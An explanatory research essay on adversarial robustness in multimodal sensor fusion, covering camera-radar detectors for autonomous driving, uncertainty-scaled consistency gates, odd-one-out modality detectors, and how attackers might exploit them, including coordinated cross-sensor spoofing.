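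*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five fusion models by distorting one sensor's data at a time. It uses blur, lens effects and false or missing radar points, not gradient attacks. For one detector, CRN, the strongest vertical blur lowered mean average precision by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%.

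Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' reliance on camera features and partly to existing filters. The detectors often propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match. This filter can exclude bad radar data but not bad camera data. If the camera is corrupted, the filter could discard correct radar points because they do not match the false image.

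They propose a gate that would check both sensors. One of its signals compares the distance estimates $d^c$ and $d^r$ from camera and radar, scaled by their uncertainties:

$$e = \frac{|d^c - d^r|}{\sigma^c + \sigma^r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If the camera places an object at 20 metres and the radar places it at 30, with uncertainties of 1 metre each, $e$ is about 5 whichever sensor is wrong. To identify the faulty one, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. Under severe corruption, the model would switch to a camera-only or radar-dominant path. They have not tested this design. The prediction also depends on earlier fused frames, so an attack that began gradually might corrupt it.

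When sensors disagree, their confidence is a weak guide to which one to trust, because an attacked input can produce a confident error even in a model that is well calibrated on clean data. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can match on every measure computed from test inputs, labels and predictions, yet differ in accuracy after the inputs change.

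Some defences don't need to identify which input is wrong. *Input sanitisation* cleans each modality separately before fusion, without comparing them, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes its use against adversarial patches. Another survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), lists a detector that checks whether sound and picture correlate over time. Detecting a mismatch is enough for a service that can reject a suspicious upload, but not for a moving car, which still needs a prediction.

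### Making a clean input look wrong

The detector gives an attacker a new target. Suppose audio, video and optical flow contribute 2, 2 and 1 to the lead of the true class, and an attack changes the audio's contribution to −2.5. The table shows the lead that remains after each possible exclusion:

| Input left out | Lead of the true class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Audio (attacked) | 3.0 |
| Video (clean) | −1.5 |
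| Optical flow (clean) | −0.5 |

Plain addition withstands this attack, but a model that wrongly excludes the video fails because it drops a correct input and keeps the corrupted one. An attacker who can influence the detector may therefore need a smaller change to the audio than one who has to outweigh both clean inputs.

Training against the complete model covers attacks that mislead the odd-one-out network in principle, since PGD can raise the loss that way. The published detection rates do not separate attacks the network missed from attacks where it flagged a clean input instead. A more direct test would maximise the classification loss together with the probability that the network flags a chosen clean modality, and would use many more than ten steps. A very confident odd-one-out network could also give ordinary PGD little gradient to follow, as CRMT's margin loss might.

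The fusion layer resembles a *mixture of experts*, a network in which a router chooses among specialised parts. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes earlier work that separates the robustness of the router from that of the experts. The fusion layer needs both, because accurate fallback networks are of little use if an attacker controls the choice between them. Training against only one kind of attack is also risky, since *Safety in Embodied AI* cites evidence that adversarial training on one channel can weaken others. Odd-one-out training reduces this risk by attacking every modality in each update.

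Consistency checks fail more completely when the attacker can coordinate several inputs. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulated such an attack on a car by inserting a false object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the laser scan, so that both sensors placed the object in the same location. If a third, clean sensor detected nothing there, a detector trained on single-modality attacks could exclude it as the outlier, even though it would be the only correct input.
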